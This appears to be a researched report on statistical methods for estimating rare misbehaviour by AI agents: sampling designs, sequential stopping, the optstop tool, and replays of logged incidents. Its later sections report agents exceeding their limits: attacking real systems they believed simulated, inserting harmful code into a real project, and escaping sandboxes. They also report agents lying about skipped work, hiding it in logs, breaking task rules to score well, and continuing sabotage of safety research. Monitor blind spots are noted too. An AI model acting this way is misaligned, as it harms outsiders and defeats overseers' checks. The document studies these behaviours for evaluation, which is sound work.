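*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting in Wu and Hilton's original setting, where the input is random and the model always picks the most probable token. Splitting expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, one in a billion is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The paper's method, GA-AMLS, starts with many internal activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It copies these, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the process with a stricter requirement each time until enough of them produce the token.

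The method draws activations from a distribution fitted to those of real inputs, so a poor fit biases the estimate, and some of the activations may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu tested it on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They took the reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that sample, which gives its reference value a relative error of 48%.

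Wu and Hilton's methods for searching inputs often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned estimates of zero. Their best extrapolation method never returned zero but tended to overestimate. GA-AMLS was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is best depends on how one scores the errors.

Ordinary squared relative error is a poor choice. As Yang and colleagues note, an estimate ten times too high costs 81, while an estimate of zero costs only 1. A method that always answered "never" would look better than one that was consistently ten times too high. A purely logarithmic score has the opposite problem, since it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a score with an adjustable balance. For a true rate P and an estimate E, it is

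∫ from P to E of (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt,

with a further weight that puts common and rare events on the same scale. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when E is zero, and α sets the balance. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. With α at 2, the low estimate costs 4.8 times as much, and for errors of a factor of 100 the ratio is 26.

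The ranking of the methods changes with α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the extrapolation method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the extrapolation method had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate, and underestimates are penalised more heavily. An evaluator should therefore decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm before choosing a method.

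### Episodes that last for hours

The experiments by Yang, Liu, Parulekar and their colleagues all used text without tools, and Yang's longest outputs had 50 tokens. An agent may write 100,000 tokens in an episode, and the episode's importance weight is the product of one probability ratio for each of those tokens. Tool responses cancel out if the environment responds to both versions of the agent in the same way. If the ratios vary independently and each typically differs from 1 by about 5%, a typical weight is off by a factor of about 1.4 over 50 tokens and about seven million over 100,000. With weights that uneven, one or two episodes will dominate any estimate.

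The evaluator could limit this by altering the agent only at a few decisions, such as whether to start the payroll check or move on. All other tokens would then have a ratio of exactly 1. But she would have to know in advance where the important decisions occur, and she would miss lies that begin elsewhere. She would also need the original model's probability for every token at those decisions. The developer can calculate these, but an outside evaluator using a commercial interface often can't.

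Splitting doesn't need such probabilities and may suit agents better. It does require pausing an episode and copying everything that could affect the rest of it, including files, the agent's notes and the state of any simulated colleagues. This is feasible in a self-contained virtual machine, but it wouldn't have been in AISI's July 2026 tests, where agents acted on the public internet.

The evaluator must also recognise which partial episodes are more likely to lead to the rare behaviour. If the agent usually looks for a workaround before it lies, a grader could spot this in the log. If it writes "check completed" at the end without warning, the earlier steps don't help predict the lie, and copying them wastes effort. An outside evaluator also can't use the model's internal activations, and in Liu and colleagues' story test, splitting on the score alone did worse than not splitting.

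Checking an estimate against plain sampling is also expensive. A reference as rough as the one with 13 toxic stories would take about a million agent episodes, or roughly $2 million at the leaderboard's average cost. Someone testing these methods on agents could start with scenarios where the behaviour occurs in 1% to 5% of episodes, because a few thousand plain runs can measure the rate directly. A match between the estimated and measured rates would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the method works for behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes, where the agent may misbehave in different ways.

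### Inputs that nobody has tried

Yang, Liu, Dorman and their colleagues all estimate the probability of an event for a fixed prompt, so an estimate of one in a million for the payroll scenario is no evidence about customs forms. Wu and Hilton, and later Parulekar and Liu, average over inputs, but only over a distribution that the analyst has specified exactly. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the inputs were independent random tokens. A model that responds badly to one such input in a billion can still fail every day if a user sends that input every morning. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift in inputs as a reason for studying rare outputs.

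Only Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour on untested inputs, and they assume that these come from the same population as the tested ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, using a rare-event method to measure the risk of each tested prompt and extrapolation to extend the results to many more. For the office agent, this could replace shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100% with useful estimates for each of the 20 scenarios. The forecast would still depend on the few worst scenarios and on whether customers' documents resemble the four templates she started from.

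## How many episodes are needed, and how should they be spread?

With money for 20 more episodes, the evaluator of the office agent could run her 20 scenarios a fourth time or run 20 new ones once each. If she wants the average rate over the wider population, an estimate from S scenarios with m episodes each has the variance

Var(p̂) = (variance between scenarios)/S + (average variance within scenarios)/(Sm).

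Adding new scenarios shrinks both terms, while repeating existing ones shrinks only the second. In pattern A, where the scenarios don't seem to differ, either choice raises the effective sample size from 60 to 80. In pattern B, a fourth round of repeats leaves it at 20, while new scenarios double it to 40. New scenarios are therefore never the worse choice statistically, but someone has to write each one, prepare its files and check that the grader can judge it.

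### Repeats or new scenarios?

Let making a scenario cost as much as c episodes, so that S scenarios with m episodes each cost S(c + m). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(c + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = cρ + (1 − ρ) + mρ + c(1 − ρ)/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

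If creating a scenario costs as much as running ten episodes, the best number of episodes per scenario is about 9 when ρ is 0.1 and about 3 when ρ is 0.5. The office evaluator's 20 scenarios with three episodes each would then cost as much as 260 episodes.

| Episodes per scenario | Scenarios (rounded) | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
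| 3 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 17 | 62 | 29 |
| 9 | 14 | 68 | 25 |
| 20 | 9 | 60 | 17 |

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, but a rough guess is enough because five episodes per scenario come within 10% of the best result in both columns of the table. When scenarios share templates, the same formula applies with templates in place of scenarios, and Qiu's results suggest that new templates then help much more than new variants.

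Other goals call for other designs:

- To judge one scenario, the evaluator needs many episodes of that scenario. Even if the agent never lies about payroll, it takes 29 clean episodes to put a 95% upper bound of 10% on the rate.
- To find out how much scenarios differ, she needs at least two episodes in each, and a third or fourth reveals more about the shape of the differences.
- To estimate only the average, when scenarios are cheap, one episode each is best. The Wilson interval then needs no correction for repeats.
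- To discover rare triggers, she should also spread out. If 2% of scenarios always provoke a lie, 60 episodes have a 70% chance of including one when each uses a new scenario, but only a 33% chance with three episodes in each of 20.

When she estimates the average over a fixed set of scenarios, the variance between scenarios doesn't add to the error. She should then give each scenario a number of episodes proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), so a scenario with a 50% rate gets 1.7 times as many as one with a 10% rate. But she doesn't know these rates, and she shouldn't stop sampling a scenario just because three episodes without a lie put its estimated variance at zero.

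### Comparing two systems

A developer often wants to know whether a new version misbehaves less than the old one. The *power* of a comparison is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two systems with rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number of independent episodes each system needs is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

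The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 435 episodes per system. If the evaluator runs three episodes per scenario and ρ is 0.25, the design effect of 1.5 raises this to about 650 episodes per system, spread over about 217 scenarios. Rarer behaviour requires more episodes, since detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 per system and detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300.

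These figures assume that the systems face different scenarios. Running both on the same scenarios helps, because a scenario that provokes one system often provokes the other, and this shared part cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. For S shared scenarios, the variance of the difference is

[variance between scenarios of (pᵢ for system 1 − pᵢ for system 2)]/S + [sum of the two within-scenario variances]/(Sm).

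If the two systems' scenario rates have a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces the number of episodes needed per system from 650 to about 400. Even a correlation near 1 would leave about 340, because pairing doesn't remove the chance variation within scenarios. Pairing also halves the number of scenarios the evaluator needs, because both systems use the same ones.

### Exact tests for small counts

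The formula above relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are as few false claims as the office evaluator found. She saw 6 in 60 episodes from the old agent and none in 60 from the modified one. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how likely such a split would be if the two versions were equally prone to lie and all episodes were independent. Under those assumptions, the six lies were equally likely to fall on any six of the 120 episodes. The chance that all six fall on the old version is 1.4%, and counting the opposite split as well gives a p-value of 2.7%. The normal approximation gives 1.2%, which overstates the evidence. If the modified agent had made one false claim, the exact p-value would have been 11%.

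Fisher's test ignores that both versions faced the same scenarios. In pattern A, six scenarios improved and none got worse. If each were equally likely to improve or get worse, the probability that all six would change in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. In pattern B, only two scenarios changed, and the same probability for two is 50%. Pattern B is therefore almost no evidence of improvement in the wider population.

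For the fixed set of 20 scenarios, pattern B is stronger evidence than pattern A. In each of its two bad scenarios, the old agent lied in all three episodes and the new one in none. If the two versions behaved alike in a scenario, the three lies would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six episodes, and only one of the 20 possible arrangements puts them all on the old agent. The probability of this happening in both scenarios is 1/400 (0.25%), or 0.5% if we also count the opposite result, where the new agent tells all the lies. The developer therefore has good evidence that the new version fixed those two situations, but hardly any that it fixed others like them.

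### How many runs do published comparisons need?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times an evaluator would have to run SWE-bench Verified to detect an improvement. One run is a pass over all 500 tasks. Across their 12 configurations, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 percentage points and the highest was 1.8. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the evaluator needs the following number of runs for each of the two agents being compared.

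| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs, or 4,500 episodes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 episodes per agent. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. On one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of tasks in ten runs at a temperature of 1.0, and between 18.2% and 21.4% at a temperature of 0. Any single run at each setting would have shown which setting did better.

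The numbers in the table are calculated as if the standard deviation were known, but ten runs of one agent give only a rough estimate of it. If the estimate is 1.5 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7, so detecting a difference of 2 points could take between 5 and 30 runs.

The table also applies only to those 500 tasks. If the difference between two agents' success rates has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the choice of 500 tasks alone gives their average difference a standard error of 1.3 points, however many times each task is run.

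A robot study shows how much a score can vary with six episodes per task variant. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) connected language models to simulated robot arms and scored their performance from 0 to 100, with partial credit. They ran one configuration 50 times on each of 54 task variants, and the overall score across all 2,700 episodes was 34.59. They then drew smaller samples from these episodes, 10,000 for each sample size. With six episodes per variant, the middle 95% of scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six episodes recorded for each variant gave a score of 36.55.

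Drawing from a pool of only 50 slightly understates the spread. After the finite-population correction, fresh samples of six episodes would vary by about ±4.2 points. Halving that to ±2.1 would take 24 episodes per variant, or about 1,300 in all.

This affects the study's main comparison. An open-weight Qwen model scored 31.39 with the new software, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a published score of 28.97 with other software. The Qwen model was run on six episodes of each of 42 tasks, without depth information. The sampling test did use depth information, so its uncertainty of ±4.2 points may not apply exactly. But if the uncertainty is similar, a gap of 2.4 points is weak evidence of any difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.90 with the new software, which is far enough above 28.97 to be convincing evidence of a difference.

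In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran all their repeats on one task, in which a coding agent improves a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were still useful for a team that only wanted a good program, because it could keep the best one.

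In 10 of their 312 runs, the delivered program broke the task's rules on the use of data. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so cheating can determine which program looks best. If every pairing broke the rules at this 3% rate, three runs would have a 9% chance of including a violation, and 52 runs would have an 82% chance. A design with enough runs to choose the best program can therefore have far too few to measure how often the agent cheats.

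### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators can run fewer episodes by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they know enough, but random fluctuations can then determine when the evaluation ends. Suppose the office agent lies in 10% of episodes, and the developer hopes to announce an observed rate of 5% or less. With 60 episodes fixed in advance, the chance of observing such a rate is 14%. If the developer checks after 20, 40 and 60 episodes and stops at the first favourable result, the chance rises to 44%. Most of the increase comes from the first check, when the result is favourable if the agent lied in at most one of the 20 episodes.

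Significance tests have the same problem. If an evaluator applies a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the overall risk rises to about 14%. With ten batches, it rises to 19%.

The classical remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend this for model evaluation and use Pocock's method, which applies the same threshold at every look. For five looks, the observed difference must exceed 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which brings the overall risk back to 5%. To keep 80% power, the evaluator must plan for up to about 23% more episodes than in a fixed design, but she will often stop well before that.

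The evaluator can stop when one of two systems is clearly better, when the two are practically equivalent, when a rate has clearly crossed a limit, or when the interval is narrow enough. Arviv and colleagues applied their method to stored results for 206 vision-language models on 31 benchmarks. Stopping when the interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%.

Their guarantee requires independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a fixed number of looks at the data. Their evaluations began with 600 observations and added 100 at a time, so the normal approximation was reasonable. A test of the office agent would end before it reached the 600 observations they used for their first look.

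A simpler exact rule for small counts is to stop once the remaining episodes can't change the verdict. If four or more lies in 60 episodes count as a failure, the evaluator can stop at the fourth lie. An agent that lies 30% of the time would usually fail after about 13 episodes. The raw share of lies at that point tends to be too high, because the last episode always contains one. Dividing the three earlier lies by the number of episodes before the last one removes this bias.

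### Bayesian and always-valid intervals

For an evaluator who accepts the prior, the reason for stopping doesn't affect the Bayesian conclusion. *Knowing When to Stop* explains that the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so 6 lies in 60 episodes lead to the same conclusion whether she planned 60 episodes or stopped there because she liked the result. But this doesn't limit how often a procedure misleads people about a particular agent. If she keeps testing until she is 95% sure that the rate of lying is below 5%, an agent with a rate of 6% gets another chance to pass each time she checks the results.

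*Always-valid intervals* give a guarantee that survives any number of looks. The chance that they all contain the true rate, from the first episode to the last, is at least 95%. One construction compares two explanations of the x lies in n episodes so far:

R(p) = [average of qˣ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ over all rates q from 0 to 1] / [pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ].

If p is the true rate, R(p) has an expected value of 1 at every stage of the test, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore contains every p for which R(p) is still below 20.

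An interval that remains valid under optional stopping is wider than the Wilson interval. For 6 lies in 60 episodes, it runs from 1.9% to 27.0%, compared with 4.7% to 20.1% for the Wilson interval. For 60 episodes with no lies, its upper limit is 11.2%. It does not account for clustering, so the episodes must still be independent.

### What optstop does

In August 2026, AISI published *optstop*, a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. It decides when each item (here, a scenario) has had enough repeats and when a whole group of items has had enough episodes. For a group, it estimates the average rate with a hierarchical model and, by default, stops when the 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It also stops if the width has levelled off, since further episodes would add little. If neither happens, the group runs to its full planned budget.

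The hierarchical model matters because unequal numbers of repeats can distort simple averages. The documentation for AISI's Inspect software suggests skipping further repeats of a scenario once its results agree. The office evaluator might, for example, stop a scenario if its first two episodes are clean and run every other scenario ten times. If every scenario has a 10% rate of lying, averaging the rates observed in each scenario will give about 3.5%, because most scenarios stop after two clean episodes and count as zero. Dividing all lies by all episodes gives the right answer in that case. But if a tenth of scenarios always produce a lie and the rest never do, dividing all lies by all episodes gives 36% instead of 10%, because the bad scenarios get five times as many episodes. A model that estimates the differences between scenarios can allow for both effects.

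Stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough is risky when the behaviour is rare. An early run of episodes without the behaviour lowers the estimated rate and narrows the interval, so the test may end before the behaviour appears. When the estimate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. AISI designed this safeguard for rare successes on hard tasks, and it doesn't apply to estimates near 100%. It therefore works for misconduct only if the evaluator records misbehaviour as 1. If the evaluator records good behaviour as 1, a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% becomes a success rate of 99.5%, and optstop doesn't widen the interval.

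A separate test of the safeguard used artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while with it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the test set the safeguard to activate for estimates below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, the 2.7% estimate would not have activated it.

The main tests in *Knowing When to Stop* covered nine settings: three kinds of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, each run ten times, for about 2,000 trials. The tool ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials across all nine settings, and 59% to 84% in those with pass-or-fail scores. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by at most 2.2 percentage points.

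A stricter analysis compared the full and shortened results item by item. In six settings the results were equivalent within a preset margin, which was ±2 points for all but the rubric scores. In the other three, including two of the three pass-or-fail settings, the evidence was too weak to decide either way. Across all nine settings combined, the average difference was 0.03 points, well within the margin. Because the shortened run was part of the full one, these comparisons measure how much stopping early changed the result, not how far either result was from the truth.

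Much of the saving came from cutting repeats that added little. When the success rate was about 5%, optstop stopped after 318 trials, having tried all 200 items an average of 1.6 times each. Someone who had planned two repeats per item instead of ten would have saved little by using it. With 100 items and five repeats, optstop saved only 46% and 52% on two pass-or-fail benchmarks.

A more serious limitation is that, in simulations without early stopping, intervals that should have contained the true population rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates a population average. Nearly all of the shortfall seems to arise because the interval describes the average over the tested items, while the simulation compared it with the rate in the population those items came from. With the simulation's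 ρ of 1/11 and ten repeats, differences between items contribute half the variance, and leaving them out should reduce coverage to about 82%. An evaluator who cares about the wider population would therefore stop too early. When the true rate was exactly 0 or 100%, the intervals never contained it.

The method also requires a random order of items, which Inspect supports but does not switch on by default. If the easy scenarios come first, the evaluation may end before the hard ones begin.

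For the office agent, optstop would rarely save any episodes. At a rate of 10%, a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide takes about 680 independent episodes, but the evaluator has planned 60. optstop would run all 60 unless the interval's width levelled off by chance.

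## When does a logged episode reveal a lasting disposition?

Suppose that in one episode the office agent claims to have done a payroll check it skipped, then edits a log file to hide the gap. The evaluator has a detailed record of a serious act and wants to know whether the agent would do it again. The act may come from a disposition, which would show up in other situations of the same kind, or from an unlucky combination of circumstances. She has to compare these explanations directly, because very different explanations can make the same count probable, and an interval around the observed rate doesn't distinguish between them.

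### Two explanations of one record

Let one hypothesis be that the agent has a harmful disposition and misbehaves in 20% of scenarios. The alternative is that it has no such disposition and misbehaves only through innocent slips, such as misreading a file, in 0.1% of scenarios. Before testing, the evaluator gives the harmful disposition a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. She updates the odds with Bayes' rule:

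new odds = old odds × (probability of the record with the disposition) / (probability of the record without it).

Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios once each, and all ten episodes are clean. An agent with the harmful disposition, which behaves cleanly in 80% of episodes, would produce this record with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. An agent without it, which behaves cleanly in 99.9% of episodes, would do so with probability 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%. The probability that the agent has the disposition therefore falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

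If the agent misbehaves in one of the ten episodes, the probability of that record is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 26.8% with the disposition and 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ = 1.0% without it. This 27-fold difference raises the probability that the agent has the disposition from 1% to about 21%. An innocent slip is still the more likely explanation, by nearly four to one.

Ten clean scenarios are reassuring only if the disposition had a chance to appear in them. If one scenario in twenty contains its trigger, an agent with the disposition misbehaves in about 1.1% of scenarios, slips included, and ten clean ones lower the probability that an agent has it only from 1% to 0.9%. An evaluator would need about 220 clean scenarios to reach 0.1%. Repeating a single scenario is no substitute, because there is a 95% chance that it lacks the trigger, so no number of clean repeats can bring the probability below 0.95%.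 If an agent with the disposition behaves well whenever it is tested, the probability stays at 1% however many clean scenarios there are.

| Assumptions | After ten clean scenarios | After one misbehaviour in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% prior, 20% rate, 0.1% slips | 0.1% | 21% |
| Only one scenario in twenty contains the trigger | 0.9% | 9% |
| The agent hides the disposition in every test | 1% | 1% |
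| Slip rate of 1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Slip rate of 0.01% | 0.1% | 73% |
| Prior of 10% | 1.2% | 75% |

The value of a clean record depends mostly on whether the tests could have triggered the behaviour. After a misbehaviour, the slip rate and the prior matter most. The assumed rate of 20% matters less, because any rate between 5% and 20% gives a result between 21% and 28%.

The evaluator rarely knows the slip rate, but the details of an episode can help her estimate it for a particular act. An agent might accidentally tick the wrong box in one scenario in a hundred, but it would hardly ever accidentally edit a log to hide a gap. If innocent causes produced such an edit in one scenario in 100,000, a single case in ten scenarios would raise the probability of a harmful disposition from 1% to 96%. One episode can therefore be strong evidence, provided she has looked for innocent causes such as a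 misleading instruction or a mistaken grader.

### Anecdotes and intentions

Evaluators may skip this comparison when a log is vivid. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) liken research on scheming by AI systems to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They criticise the ape research for relying on anecdotes and for reading human traits into the animals. In a well-known anecdote from that time, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have coined a name for the swan, or signed for the water and then the bird. To tell which, one would need to know how often she produced pairs of signs that meant nothing together.

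Anthropic corrected a similar overinterpretation in 2026. In July, it suggested that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations because they believed the targets were simulated. Its evidence was that the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief from the models' statements alone.

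Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself, and they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the incoming evidence real at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of biased reasoning. But part of the gap may be reasonable, because the original prompt said there was no internet access and the separate copies weren't given that context.

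The critique of anecdotes applies to claims about intentions and tendencies, but much less to the claim that a system *can* do something. If a developer says that its agent never acts against outsiders, one verified episode refutes this, however many clean episodes there were. One episode can also be enough to justify some decisions. A laboratory that learns its agents can attack real systems from inside a test has good reason to cut off internet access before anyone has measured how often they do it.

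### Replaying a logged episode

An evaluator can turn a single logged episode into a measurement by resampling it. The evaluator picks a point in the episode, gives the model everything it had seen up to then, and lets it continue many times. The share of replays in which the model acts the same way estimates the probability of that act in that situation. This can save a lot of computing, since the episodes in Anthropic's incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

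Replays can show whether a logged action was typical of the model. In one of the incidents, an internal research model lost access to its assigned target, decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, and broke into an outside company's system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the episode from that point, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the logged stop does not show that the model is disposed to stop once it notices real harm. Its earlier mistake about the internet was more typical, and the model repeated it in 75% of replays of that part of the log.

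Anthropic leaves open what the 5.5% implies for a longer run. Suppose the model continues for ten such windows, or about 100 actions. If each window brings an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it stops at some point is

1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 43%.

If the windows are fully correlated, some continuations stop immediately and the rest never do, so the chance remains 5.5%. For partial correlation, the beta-binomial model gives values in between, with ρ now being the correlation between windows of the same continuation.

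| Correlation between windows | Chance of stopping within 10 windows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 5.5% |

Over 50 windows, the chance of at least one stop would be 94% if the windows are independent and 5.5% if they are fully correlated. Longer replays could distinguish these cases, since twenty continuations of 100 actions each should produce about nine stops if the windows are independent and about one if they are fully correlated. More ten-action replays can't, because the chance in a single window is 5.5% however correlated the windows are.

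### What a replay inherits

A replay starts from a fixed history, which may be part of the cause of what the model does next. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 log. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A few turns of earlier misconduct can thus make further misconduct more likely, so the rate in a replay may be far above the rate in a fresh episode.

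The two rates are connected by

rate in fresh episodes = chance of reaching the situation × rate in replays from it,

if there is only one such route to the behaviour. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the log, compared with 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI had run Mythos 5 in 43 episodes. If one of them reached that point, the Wilson interval for reaching it is 0.4% to 12%, and the rate of such attacks in fresh episodes could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%. Further replays would make the 83% more precise but would barely narrow this range.

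UK AISI has also run continuation tests for sabotage of safety research, which measure whether a model carries on with sabotage that is already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. These figures are weak evidence of how often each model would start sabotage itself.

When evaluators replay one model's log with another model, the second model continues from actions it might never have taken. Anthropic started such replays at three points just before harmful actions and recorded how often each model declined to proceed on the next turn. The figures below are approximate.

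| Log | Model that produced the log | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 declined in every replay of one log and in almost none of another. The three logs cover only three situations, no matter how many times each is replayed. They also put the original models at a disadvantage, because each log was chosen for what its original model did next.

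Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 log at many actions and asked the model, as a follow-up, whether its behaviour might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers right after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions. Anthropic notes that more answers from the same actions would add little precision because such answers are highly correlated, like the repeats of a scenario in pattern B.

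### Edits, invented outputs and graders

Replaying a logged episode with edits can test what caused an action. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, the internal model's stopping rate fell from 5.5% to zero. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time. A neutral opening sentence also raised the rate, to 14%, so merely putting words into the model's reasoning changes its behaviour. The effect of the statement about reality is therefore the difference between 14% and 100%.

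Replays of several turns need new tool outputs, and Anthropic had another Claude model invent them. If an invented output looks wrong, the model being tested may correctly infer that it is in a simulation. This risk grows with the length of the replay, so very long continuations are a less reliable way to settle the question of correlated windows.

Graders also make mistakes, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single rates. If a grader has the same sensitivity s and false-positive rate f in both conditions, the false alarms cancel and the observed difference is (s − f) times the true one. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true gap of 40 points would appear as 34. The drop to zero with an invented company name also suggests that the grader wasn't reporting stops that hadn't happened.

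The grader's errors don't cancel between conditions if they depend on the condition. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. With the reasoning visible, the monitor had also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. An edit that changes what a model writes could therefore change the grader's verdict even if the model's actions stay the same.

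### Starting again from the beginning

Running new episodes in a rebuilt scenario avoids the inherited history. Anthropic did this with an automated auditor, a language model that sets up the scenario, simulates its environment and tries to provoke misconduct. In one scenario, a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Anthropic counted episodes with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another set of tasks, the tested model could finish ordinary programming work only by breaking out of its *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment.

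| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking exercise had 150 episodes for each of the three models that Anthropic discusses in detail. If the episodes were independent, the Wilson intervals are 24–39% for Opus 5 and 26–41% for Mythos 5.1, so the test can't distinguish these two models, but Mythos 5 is clearly worse than both. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all its replications. The sandbox results contradict this, since Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often than Mythos 5.

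Another scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of episodes. The scenario can therefore elicit the attack, which makes its absence in the other eight models more informative.

In every harmful episode of the hacking exercise, the model treated something in the environment as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful episodes. In the other 24%, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people it met were bots or actors. The models were right that the environment was simulated in these tests, which makes it hard to say how they would act in a real one. Anthropic also warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because its auditor looks for ways to elicit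 harm.

### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

In October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues published AISI's own investigation of the attack on the software project. They first ran replays that started from a summary of the agent's earlier work, which the agent relies on when its log grows too long for a model to read at once. The summary came from just before the model submitted the harmful code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They ran 25 replays for each of ten models at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, or 225 per model. A simulator supplied the tool outputs for up to 50 turns.

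Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay with all 16 clarifications in place. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more than half the time, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. The Wilson interval for that rate is 4% to 30%, which applies only to replays of this summary and not to prohibitions in general.

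Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. But only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

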